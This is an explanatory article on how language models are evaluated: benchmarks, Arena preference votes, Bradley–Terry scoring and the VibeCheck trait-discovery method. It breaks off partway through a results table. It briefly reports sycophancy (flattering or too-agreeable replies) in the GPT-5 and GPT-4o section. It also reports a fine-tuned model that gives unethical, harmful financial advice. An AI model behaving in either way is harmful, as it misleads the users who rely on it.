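# Correctness, style and user preference in the evaluation of language models

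## Correctness benchmarks, preference votes and how votes become rankings

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use these models to answer questions, draft documents, write code and hold conversations. Evaluation means measuring how well a model does these things. Developers use the results to judge whether a new version is better than the last, and buyers use them to choose between products.

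Public comparisons of language models rely mostly on correctness benchmarks and preference votes. A correctness benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match a known right answer or pass an automatic check. A preference vote comes from a person who reads two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes fixed questions with known answers as the most common evaluation method, partly because such tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them.

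Style is the manner of a response (its length, formatting, tone and wording), as distinct from what it asserts. Two responses can make the same assertions in very different styles. A trait is a nameable axis on which two responses can differ, such as formal to friendly. VibeCheck, a method for finding traits automatically, calls them "vibes".

### How a benchmark scores an answer

Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions. A well-known example is MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects. An item might read: "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide, (D) argon." The stored answer, or key, is B. An evaluator gives the model the question and the options, usually with an instruction to end with a single letter. A script extracts that letter from the response and compares it with the key. A match earns one point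 and anything else earns zero. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so a score of 30% indicates almost no knowledge.

Programming questions need a different check, because thousands of programs can solve the same problem. In HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the evaluator runs the model's program on inputs with known outputs. For example, an instruction might be "Write a function that receives a list of whole numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value." The function should return 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 4 for the list 5, 5, 4. A program that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last entry passes the first test but returns 5 on the second, so it earns zero for the item.

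The final score is an average, so a model that gets 830 of 1,000 items right scores 83%. The sampling error is a little over two percentage points either way, so another model that scores 84% may be no better. An answer of just "B" gets the same credit as a page of explanation that ends in "B".

### How a battle works

The best-known source of preference votes is Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it began under LMSYS, a collaboration of researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, and later became a separate project named LMArena. It has since shortened its name to Arena.

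A single comparison on the site is called a battle. The visitor types any prompt, and two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B", answer it side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the four buttons that Arena offered in 2023 and 2024: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, gives the same order of events. The same two models answer any follow-up prompts until the visitor votes, and then the site draws a new pair.

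Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the vote. Visitors to Arena can also choose which models to compare and see their names, but its *FAQ* states that only votes cast while both models are anonymous count towards the rankings. A model's responses sometimes reveal its identity, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker.

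The site draws pairs of models at random, but with unequal probabilities. In the early data, Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs of similar strength, whose outcomes are hardest to predict. They later developed a rule that picks a pair in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it. An extra vote reduces uncertainty far more for a pair with ten votes than for one with a thousand. To keep this uneven sampling from distorting the ranking, they weight each vote by one divided by the probability of drawing its pair.

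"Tie" and "both are bad" carry different information. Chen and colleagues model a voter who perceives the quality of each response and has a private threshold for what is acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" when even the better response falls below that threshold. This is an absolute judgement, whereas a vote for A or B is relative and does not show whether either response was good.

Compar:IA, the French government's public voting site, opened in October 2024 and follows much the same procedure, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. A user ticks a box consenting to reuse of the data, writes a prompt and reads two unlabelled responses. The user can react to individual messages or vote on the whole conversation. The site then names the models and shows the estimated energy use of each response. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins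 a Vote?*, describe the choice as a winner or a tie. In their data, 72% of the votes that produced a winner came from random pairs, 19% from pairs that users had selected themselves, and most of the rest from a mode that sets a large model against a small one.

### Who votes

Neither site recruits a representative sample of users. By January 2024 Arena had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected these users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Arena now describes a wider community that includes students, developers and "everyday users", without giving the share of each. Voting is optional, and LMArena told visitors that there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure. People who read two responses and leave without voting therefore have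 no effect on the ranking.

Compar:IA requires no account and pays users nothing. By February 2026 it had recorded more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. Termignon and colleagues take the absence of rewards as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous public interest. This is less true of some users than others, because schools and universities use the site widely and pupils may be comparing models as a class exercise. The researchers also acknowledge that self-selection and the mix of prompts influence the results, and they call the leaderboard positions indicative.

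### From votes to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Arena and compar:IA both rank language models using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates one strength score per model from all the battles together. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* explains why ranking models by the percentage of battles won works badly. Under that method, a model with three wins from three battles has a perfect record on almost no evidence, and a win over a weak opponent counts as much as a win over a strong one.

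The Bradley-Terry model is easiest to derive from odds. Win odds are the probability of winning a battle divided by the probability of losing, so a language model that wins 75% of the time has odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects some two dozen justifications for the method. One of the simplest starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1955 proposal that odds multiply along a chain. If A has odds of 2 against B, and B has odds of 3 against C, then A must have odds of 6 against C.

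Now choose any model as a reference, R, and define every model's strength s as its odds against R. By the chain rule, A's odds against B equal A's odds against R multiplied by R's odds against B. R's odds against B are one divided by B's strength, so:

odds(A beats B) = sA / sB

Strengths are always positive and can differ enormously, so it is convenient to work with their natural logarithms. Write bA = ln(sA) and bB = ln(sB). The odds become exp(bA − bB), and since a probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds:

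P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bA − bB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every model's score changes no prediction. Analysts therefore have to anchor the scale, for instance by setting one model's score to zero or by making all the scores sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*). For the same reason, they cannot tell from the scores whether the models as a group are good or bad.

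Analysts estimate the scores with logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle is one row of data and each model has one column. The row holds +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

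A small invented example shows what this achieves. A and B meet 100 times, and A wins 55. B and C meet 100 times, and B wins 75. A and C never meet. On raw win rate B comes first, with 120 wins from 200 battles (60%) against A's 55%, even though A beat B more often than it lost. B's record looks better only because B also faced the weaker C. The Bradley–Terry calculation runs as follows:

- A's odds against B are 55/45 = 1.22, so bA − bB = ln(1.22) = 0.20.
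- B's odds against C are 75/25 = 3, so bB − bC = ln(3) = 1.10.
- With C anchored at zero, B scores 1.10 and A scores 1.30.
- A's predicted odds against C are 1.22 × 3 = 3.67, a win probability of 78.6%.

A now ranks first, and the model has predicted the result of a match that never took place. Suppose A and C then meet 100 times and A wins only 70. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the regression gives the scores that fit them best overall, which are 1.01 for A, 0.93 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that A beats B 51.8% of the time, compared with the 55% observed.

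Ranking language models by a single score assumes that if most voters prefer A to B and B to C, most also prefer A to C. This may not hold. If most prefer C to A instead, no single set of scores can represent their preferences. Fang and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that real comparisons always fit this assumption and who have built statistical models that relax it.

Ties need separate treatment because the plain formula allows only a win or a loss. Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties from their analysis. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of battles, scores a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. Statisticians have also extended the formula to give ties their own probability.

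### Converting between score gaps, odds and probabilities

Leaderboards rarely print raw scores. Many convert them to a scale like chess's Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Zilinskas and colleagues use the formula rating = 1000 + 400 × b / ln(10), where b is the raw score, so one unit of raw score is worth about 174 points.

| Gap in raw score | Gap in points | Win odds | Win probability |
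|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.104 | 18 | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| 0.405 | 70 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.693 | 120 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 1.099 | 191 | 3 | 75% |
| 2.303 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |

On the Compar:IA leaderboard of June 2026, the top model had 1153 points, the tenth had 1114 and the last of the 112 had 673. If the public leaderboard uses the same 400-point convention, the top model should beat the tenth about 56% of the time and the last about 94% of the time. A nine-place gap near the top can therefore reflect a preference that a casual user would hardly notice.

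Studies of votes often report a result as a percentage change in win odds, which is easy to misread as a change in win probability. Suppose a feature of a response is associated with 11% higher odds of winning. For a model that wins half its battles, the odds rise from 1 to 1.11 and the win probability from 50% to 1.11/2.11 = 52.6%. For a model that wins 75%, the odds rise from 3 to 3.33 and the probability to 76.9%. For one that wins 90%, the same change in odds adds less than one percentage point.

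### Confounders, automated judges and agreement

A confounder is a factor that affects both the feature under study and the vote, so their association misstates the feature's effect on the vote. If longer responses win more battles, voters may like length itself, or they may like step-by-step explanations, which make a response both longer and better. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang raise this possibility about their own method, which adds measured style differences to the regression as extra variables.

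Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often replace the voter with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' responses, usually by following written instructions. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents LLM judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences.

Developers train a reward model on preference data to predict which response people will prefer, then use it to train other models. It also uses the Bradley–Terry formula. As Fang and colleagues show, the difference between two responses' rewards, r(x) − r(y), replaces the difference between two models' scores. Here r is a neural network that assigns a number to any response. Each reward therefore applies to a single response, whereas a leaderboard score applies to a model across all its battles.

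Raw percentage agreement can overstate how well an LLM judge agrees with people, or people with one another, because two raters who vote at random between two responses will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each choose the left-hand response half the time and agree on 80% of battles, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If both choose the left-hand response 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

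## What a single correctness score leaves out

A correctness benchmark gives every right answer the same mark. Many responses to a question can be right, but users prefer some of them to others. The score cannot reproduce users' ranking of these responses, and averaging it over a thousand questions does not recover the missing information.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring differences in models' manner, illustrate this with a question about the acronym HTTP. Every model in their example expands it correctly. GPT-5.5 keeps its response very short. The Claude and Mistral models write more engagingly, with more bold type and emojis, and Claude's response is wordier than the others. Three invented answers give an idea of the range:

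- "HyperText Transfer Protocol."
- "HTTP stands for HyperText Transfer Protocol, the set of rules that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages."
- "Great question! HTTP is short for HyperText Transfer Protocol. Your browser uses it every time you open a web page. Want to know what the S in HTTPS adds?"

A script that checks for the correct expansion of the abbreviation gives each answer one point. An engineer who has forgotten what the letters stand for probably wants the first answer, but a pupil new to the term will learn more from the second or third.

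Style can vary even within one model. The September 2025 version of *Feedback Forensics* compared GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-4o accessed through OpenAI's API. Both correctly stated what HTTP stands for, but the ChatGPT version used more bold type and emojis. Evaluators usually run benchmarks through the API, so they may never see the style that most users get.

Some matters of style can be checked once the user asks for them. If the prompt asks for fewer than fifty words, a script can count them. *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists IFBench, which covers 58 verifiable constraints of this general kind. The objection to correctness scores therefore mainly concerns style that users care about but don't specify.

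Two episodes suggest that a ranking of models by correctness can differ from a ranking by user preference. If the two rankings matched, what a correctness score leaves out might do no harm when comparing models. They could match if users' tastes cancelled out, or if the most accurate models were also the most pleasant to read.

### Llama 3 and the Arena votes of 2024

In April 2024, Meta released Llama-3-70b, a model anyone could download. Within weeks it ranked roughly level with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on Arena's English-language leaderboard, although its benchmark results were clearly lower. Its developers reported 82.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus and 86.4% for the original GPT-4.

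How large a lead in votes should a gap of 4.8 points on MMLU produce? Imagine voters who always spot an error. When only one response is right, they choose it. When both are right or both are wrong, they have no other preference and split evenly. If a is the share of questions that only model A gets right, and b the share that only model B gets right, then:

P(A wins) = a + (1 − a − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

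The difference a − b equals the gap between the two accuracy scores, because the questions that both models get right cancel out. Claude 3 Opus should therefore beat Llama-3-70b in 50% + 2.4% = 52.4% of battles, which is a lead of about 17 points on a leaderboard that uses the 400-point convention. Real voters miss some errors, which would shrink the lead further.

A small preference for Llama's manner would cancel a lead of this size. If the two models make their errors independently, both will be right or both wrong on about 74% of questions. Llama ties with Claude overall if it wins 53% of the votes on those questions to Claude's 47%. The result is therefore less surprising than it looked in 2024, because voters who care about accuracy could still produce it if they had mild preferences about something else in the many battles that accuracy does not decide.

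The calculation treats Arena prompts as if they were MMLU questions, but many, such as requests for a poem or a birthday message, have no answer key. *What's Up with Llama 3?* (May 2024), an analysis by the Arena team, found that Llama 3 did best on open-ended writing and creative prompts and lost more often on mathematics and coding. Its win rate against the top models also fell as prompts became harder. The mix of prompts may therefore explain part of the puzzle. If most prompts are easy enough for every leading model, an advantage on difficult questions will rarely affect a vote.

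The prompts cannot easily explain the whole result. On an easy prompt that both models handle well, voters who don't care about style should split evenly, but Llama won more than an even share on some kinds of prompt. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) then looked for traits, such as friendliness, that might explain the votes that the prompts don't.

### The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025

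OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. The new model was an improvement by the usual measures. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's responses, with web search on, were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. OpenAI also said it had deliberately changed the model's manner, making it "less effusively agreeable" and reducing its use of unnecessary emojis.

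Many users asked for GPT-4o back. They complained on Reddit and elsewhere that GPT-5's replies were shorter and colder, and *MIT Technology Review* interviewed people who were grieving for the old model as they might for a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and it returned to their menus the following week. On 15 August OpenAI also changed GPT-5 to make it "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". The company said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

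OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates how many people liked it, since free users could not select it and most people stay with the default, but it suggests that the protest came from a committed minority.

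Other things besides style changed at the launch. The system that decided whether a question needed slow, careful reasoning failed on the first day, and Altman acknowledged that this made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. People also lost a familiar tool without warning, and some had built working routines around it. We cannot tell from the complaints how much of the anger each cause produced. OpenAI's response is better evidence that style mattered, because the company changed GPT-5's tone within days and would have had little reason to do so if the failed switching system had been the whole problem.

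Preference votes did not predict the protest either, as GPT-5 entered Arena's text leaderboard in first place. The ranked version used a high level of reasoning, while many ChatGPT users received a quicker, plainer version. Arena visitors were also judging a few responses from unnamed models, whereas the protesters had talked to GPT-4o for months and knew which model they were missing. Arena votes reflect reactions to tone and layout that a correctness score omits, but they cannot measure an attachment that grows over many conversations.

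### Adding criteria chosen in advance

The obvious remedy is to score more qualities. Researchers at Stanford did this in 2022 with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). They tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, including question answering and summarisation, and measured up to seven qualities in each: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to small changes in the prompt, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM showed that a model could lead on one measure and trail on another. However, it did little to capture style, so a curt answer and a warm one can receive the same marks on all seven measures.

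Later suites cover manner directly. Artificial Analysis added AA-PersonalityBench to its catalogue in October 2026, describing it as a measure of how models communicate "rather than whether they are correct". In the first part, judges rate 30 personality traits, which the company combines into eight indexes. The second part measures 21 characteristics of communication. The prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well on them, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts resemble their own use.

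Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations behind the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, and AA-PersonalityBench is not one of them. Any combined score would require someone to decide how much each quality counts, which the measurements cannot settle, and reporting the results separately avoids that decision. Suppose that model X scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for warmth, while model Y scores 80 and 75. With equal weights, Y wins by 77.5 to 75. If accuracy counts double, X wins by 80 to 78.3.

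The difficulty grows with the number of criteria. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues assembled 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks to assess how models affect people's learning, relationships and health. They simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models and had an LLM judge score them. The models' rankings shifted with the age of the simulated user and with the weights the researchers chose. Majority ratings by human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed (Cohen's kappa of 0.667), so the scoring was fairly reliable, but even better scoring would not stop the rankings from depending on the weights.

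Everyone wants higher accuracy, but more of a stylistic trait is not always better, since a response can be too concise or too chatty. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues handle this by labelling each behaviour as beneficial or harmful, with expert guidance. That suits a study of human welfare, where experts may know better than users what does harm, but it is less suited to finding out what users enjoy. A preference vote reflects both whether a trait helps or hurts and how much it matters, without anyone having to state either, although the analyst must then work out which features the voters were responding to.

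### Whether the chosen criteria are the ones users care about

Dunlap and colleagues object to earlier suites, including HELM, mainly because a list of criteria drawn up in advance can miss what matters. They argue that the relevant qualities depend on the task. Tone and creativity may be crucial in fiction, and efficiency and readability in code, but a fixed list applies the same criteria to both.

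Some differences are also too odd to anticipate. Findeis and colleagues report that OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins far too often because of flawed personality training. No reasonable list of communication traits would have included goblins beforehand. An evaluator could still have found the pattern by comparing the models' responses with those of other models and looking for any differences.

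Dunlap and colleagues used real votes from Arena battles between Llama-3-70b and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to compare traits that their system had discovered in the responses with a list of ten written beforehand. The discovered traits predicted the votes better, with an accuracy of 61% where guessing would give 50%. This is evidence for discovering traits, but the fixed list was a fairly weak baseline. GPT-4o wrote it when the researchers asked for common ways in which models' outputs differ, and a list based on interviews with users might have done better. Even the discovered traits left most of the variation in votes unexplained.

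Criteria borrowed from human psychology also may not describe how a model behaves. The Big Five is a standard scheme that describes people by five broad dimensions, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Researchers have given its questionnaires to language models and treated the answers as a profile of each model. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice by the standards psychologists apply to tests. Models do produce recognisably different profiles. But their answers also depend on the layout of the questions and the order of the options, and what a model reports about itself may not match how it writes.

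Fixed lists still have a clear advantage, because if the criteria change with every pair of models, nobody can say whether this year's model is friendlier than last year's. Findeis and colleagues built a toolkit that can discover traits automatically, but they used a hand-picked list for their main experiments so that results would be comparable across models and datasets. They drew the list partly from traits that automatic methods had already found. Researchers can thus use automatic discovery to find candidate traits and then track them over time with a fixed list.

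### The case for narrow benchmarks

Designers of correctness benchmarks leave style out on purpose because, in their view, a score that changed with tone would be a faulty measure of knowledge. It would also be unfair for a model to lose marks for writing "The answer is B" when the key has only "B", so Artificial Analysis extracts answers in ways that allow for valid variations in how models write them.

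A score that ignores style is also hard to influence with presentation. AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, gives a model office tasks in simulated business software. A program then checks the final state of the databases to see which objectives the model has met, and the task earns zero if the model has broken something it was supposed to leave alone. The model's description of its work does not affect the score. Anyone with access to the test can rerun the check and get the same result, whereas two voters shown the same pair of responses may disagree for good reasons.

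Correctness also matters to users in ways that their reactions do not show. Someone who asks about a dosage because they do not know it may vote for a warm, well-organised reply that gets it wrong. Dunlap and colleagues call correctness one "vibe" among many, a useful reminder of how much attention it gets. But unlike friendliness or formality, correctness has consequences that do not depend on whether the reader notices it. A measure of what users experience would miss this harm, just as a measure of correctness misses tone.

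The defence is strongest for tests checked by a program, but many newer benchmarks do not work that way. Long reports and medical advice have no single right answer, so LLM judges mark them against a list of requirements, called a rubric. A longer reply can meet more of those requirements by mentioning more things. Artificial Analysis adjusts scores for length when it runs HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Presentation can therefore affect a score meant to measure only content, and evaluators have to correct for it much as analysts of preference votes do.

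Defenders also argue that these tests were never presented as measures of satisfaction. This is true of MMLU, and much of the blame falls on readers who treat a test of academic knowledge as a guide to which assistant they will like. The argument is weaker for composite scores that publishers offer as general comparisons. Artificial Analysis warns that its Intelligence Index "may not apply directly to every use case", but also says it is confident that no other existing metric gives a more useful overall comparison of language models.

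That index no longer measures only correctness. One of its most heavily weighted components is AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15% and gives models long business projects that end in reports, spreadsheets and slides. LLM judges check each piece of work against a rubric, then compare it with another model's work on the quality of the analysis and, separately, on how professionally it is presented. The company treats presentation as part of doing the job well when a client or manager will read the work.

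## How VibeCheck finds and tests stylistic traits

A preference vote records which response a user liked better, but not why. VibeCheck, which Dunlap and colleagues built in 2024, looks for the reasons by comparing two models' responses to the same prompts. It lists traits, measures how well each one distinguishes the models, and estimates how each one relates to the votes.

Each trait has a name and a description of its two ends, such as "Tone: low is formal, high is friendly". Dunlap and colleagues want a trait to meet three conditions. Separate judges should agree on which response ranks higher on it, one model's responses should rank higher more often than the other's, and the trait should help predict votes. Frequent use of the letter "e" might meet the first two conditions, but it is unlikely to help predict votes.

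### The algorithm

VibeCheck works in rounds, usually three. In the first round, GPT-4o reads 20 randomly chosen battles, five at a time, and lists ways in which the two models' responses differ. It is instructed to choose traits that a person could easily apply and that do not overlap. The lists still contain many near-duplicates, so a clustering program groups traits with similar wording. GPT-4o then merges those that would give a user the same information, such as "emotional tone" and "empathy", and cuts the list to ten. It is also instructed to avoid vague traits such as "content quality", because a high score on them would have no clear meaning.

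Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then judge a larger set of battles. For each trait, a judge is given the prompt and both responses and picks the response that is higher on that trait. The score is 1 if model A's response is higher, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if the two are equal or the trait does not apply. For example, a trait about coding style does not apply when neither response contains code.

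The order of the responses can affect an LLM judge's verdict, so each judge scores every battle twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the verdict changes with the order, that judge's score becomes 0. VibeCheck averages the two judges' scores and rounds 0.5 to 1 and −0.5 to −1, so one judge's verdict decides the score if the other judge is neutral. Opposite verdicts give a score of 0.

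VibeCheck next drops any trait on which the judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, is below 0.2. It also drops traits with a separability below 0.05. Separability is the average score over all n battles:

separability = (v1 + v2 + … + vn) / n

Here v1 is the trait's score in the first battle, v2 its score in the second, and so on. The result lies between −1 and 1. The sign shows only which model scores higher on the trait, so a trait with a separability of −0.3 distinguishes the models just as well as one with 0.3.

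No filter checks the third condition, that the trait matters to users. Dunlap and colleagues assume that traits meet this condition because they told GPT-4o to look for differences that would be useful to know about.

The scores on the remaining traits feed two logistic regressions. One predicts which model wrote the first of two responses, and the other predicts whether the first response won:

P(A wrote the first response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w0 + w1x1 + … + wkxk)))

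P(the first response won) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c0 + c1x1 + … + ckxk)))

Here x1 to xk are the scores of the first response relative to the second on each of the k traits, and w and c are the fitted weights. The second equation has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but uses differences in traits instead of the difference between two models' strengths. If the weight on humour is 0.4, being the funnier response multiplies the odds of winning by exp(0.4) = 1.49, with the other traits unchanged. Dunlap and colleagues test both regressions on battles they did not use for fitting.

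A new round begins with the battles for which the first regression predicted the wrong author. GPT-4o reads a sample of these and looks for differences that the existing traits do not cover. The new traits go through the same scoring and filtering, and those that pass are added to the list. After three to five rounds, further traits hardly improve the predictions of authorship. The search does not use votes, and even the ten traits used for the reported results are the ones that best identify the models.

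### A ten-battle example

Suppose models A and B meet in ten battles and the trait is friendliness. A score of 1 means A's response is friendlier. The scores below are invented, and each judge's score already accounts for the swapped order.

| Battle | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Combined score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
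| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 0 | B |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | B |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | A |

- **Agreement.** The judges agree on eight battles out of ten. Judge 1 gives the scores 1, 0 and −1 in six, two and two battles, and judge 2 gives them in four, three and three. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.69. The trait passes.
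- **Separability.** Five scores of 1 and two of −1 give (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The trait passes again.
- **Identifying the author.** Someone who guesses that A wrote the friendlier response is right five times and wrong twice. Tossing a coin for the other three battles gives an expected accuracy of 65%. With a single trait, this figure is always 50% plus half the separability.
- **Predicting the vote.** The friendlier response won battles 1, 2, 5 and 9 and lost battles 3, 4 and 10. Its win odds are 4/3 = 1.33, so the weight on friendliness is ln(1.33) = 0.29 if c0 is zero. Someone who bets on the friendlier response, and tosses a coin for the other three battles, is right 55% of the time.

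Friendliness identifies the models fairly well here but does little to predict the votes. Four wins out of seven could also be luck, so a real analysis needs hundreds of battles.

Separability mixes how often a trait appears with how reliably it points to one model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, pull the two apart. They define frequency as the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the responses, and accuracy as the share of those pairs in which the expected model is higher. A score of the same form as separability is then:

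frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

In the example, the frequency is 0.7 and the accuracy is 5/7, which gives 0.3 again. A trait that appears in a tenth of pairs and always marks the same model scores 0.1. A trait that appears in every pair but marks the expected model only 55% of the time also scores 0.1.

VibeCheck can miss traits that are rare but important. Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a version further trained on risky financial advice. One difference they found was that the retrained version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This was correct every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of pairs. Its score would therefore be 0.034, and VibeCheck would remove it for falling below the threshold of 0.05. GPT-4o might not even propose it, because a random sample of 20 battles has only about a 50% chance of containing at least one example.

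### Llama 3 against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus

Dunlap and colleagues used VibeCheck to try to explain why Llama-3-70b did unexpectedly well on Arena. They fitted the regressions to 839 of its battles against the two rival models and tested them on another 839. Llama won half of the battles.

VibeCheck found that Llama wrote more enthusiastically and informally, used more bold type and italics, gave more examples, made more jokes and commented less on ethics. It also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. One visitor asked whether they and the model would be "on squeaking terms" if the visitor were a mouse. Llama answered with more puns, while GPT-4 explained that they would find a way to communicate. Another visitor asked whether Iran's supreme leader was a real-life Dr. Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films. Llama pointed out that the leader had no cat to stroke, while the other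 model called the comparison inaccurate and inappropriate.

Voters tended to prefer responses with humour, emphasis on key points and less commentary on ethics. Llama had all of these traits, so its style may have helped it keep up with models that did better on benchmarks.

The table gives the percentage of test battles in which each list of traits correctly predicted the author or the vote. GPT-4o wrote the fixed list without seeing any responses.

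| Traits | All: author | All: vote | STEM: author | STEM: vote | Writing: author | Writing: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 68.7 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 74.1 | 60.6 |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.3 | 59.3 | 68.7 | 57.3 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Fixed list | 72.1 | 61.1 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 75.0 | 59.5 |

In the detailed results of Dunlap and colleagues' paper, the fixed list predicted votes with 61.1% accuracy across all prompts, and the discovered traits with 59.3%. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *So What's the Vibe?* (2026), which reprints the study, gives the same figures. They do not support the paper's abstract and introduction, which say the discovered traits reached 61% accuracy and beat the fixed list. With 839 test battles, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the two lists predicted votes about equally well. On writing prompts, the discovered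 traits led by only about seven battles out of 277.

The discovered traits were clearly better at identifying the author, partly because each new round of the search looks for traits in battles where VibeCheck got the author wrong. Between the first and third rounds, accuracy in identifying authors rose by almost 12 points, while accuracy in predicting votes fell slightly. Searching the battles whose winners it had failed to predict might have found traits that mattered more to voters.

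Even an accuracy of about 60% shows a link between traits and votes. Llama won half of its battles, so recognising its responses does not help predict the winner. The traits must therefore carry some information about which of Llama's responses won.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have long since surpassed them. The findings about Llama's jokes therefore don't apply to current products, but anyone can run the same analysis on newer models.

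### Technical prompts and writing prompts

GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts into three categories: STEM (including coding), writing and conversation, and other. Llama won 44% of the STEM battles and 57% of the writing battles. VibeCheck also found fewer stylistic differences on STEM prompts, where only seven traits passed the separability filter.

The traits predicted votes better on writing prompts than on STEM prompts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that factual accuracy matters more to users who ask technical questions, which is plausible. On STEM prompts, the traits predicted 57.3% of votes correctly, only slightly better than the 56% achieved by always predicting that Llama would lose.

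The fixed list applies the same ten traits to writing and STEM prompts, so the results can be compared directly. Humorous and emotionally expressive responses tended to win on writing prompts and lose on STEM prompts. Logical rigour had the strongest link with winning on STEM prompts but made little difference on writing prompts.

Llama was the funnier model, and it was stronger at writing but weaker at mathematics and coding. Its jokes would therefore accompany winning responses on writing prompts and losing responses on technical ones, even if voters didn't care about humor. Another possible explanation is that people enjoy jokes in a story and dislike them in a proof. Comparing Llama's humorous and serious responses to similar technical questions would help to separate the two. The contrast could also partly reflect the voters, since people who ask technical questions may have different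 tastes from those who ask for stories.

### Mathematics, summaries and captions

Three further experiments used datasets without human votes. Dunlap and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the better response in each pair, and discarded ties. The results therefore show what two language models prefer, and people might choose differently.

| Task | Favoured model and its opponent | Favoured model's win rate | Accuracy on author | Accuracy on preference |
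|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-4o, Llama-3-405B | 76% | 97.1% | 72.8% |
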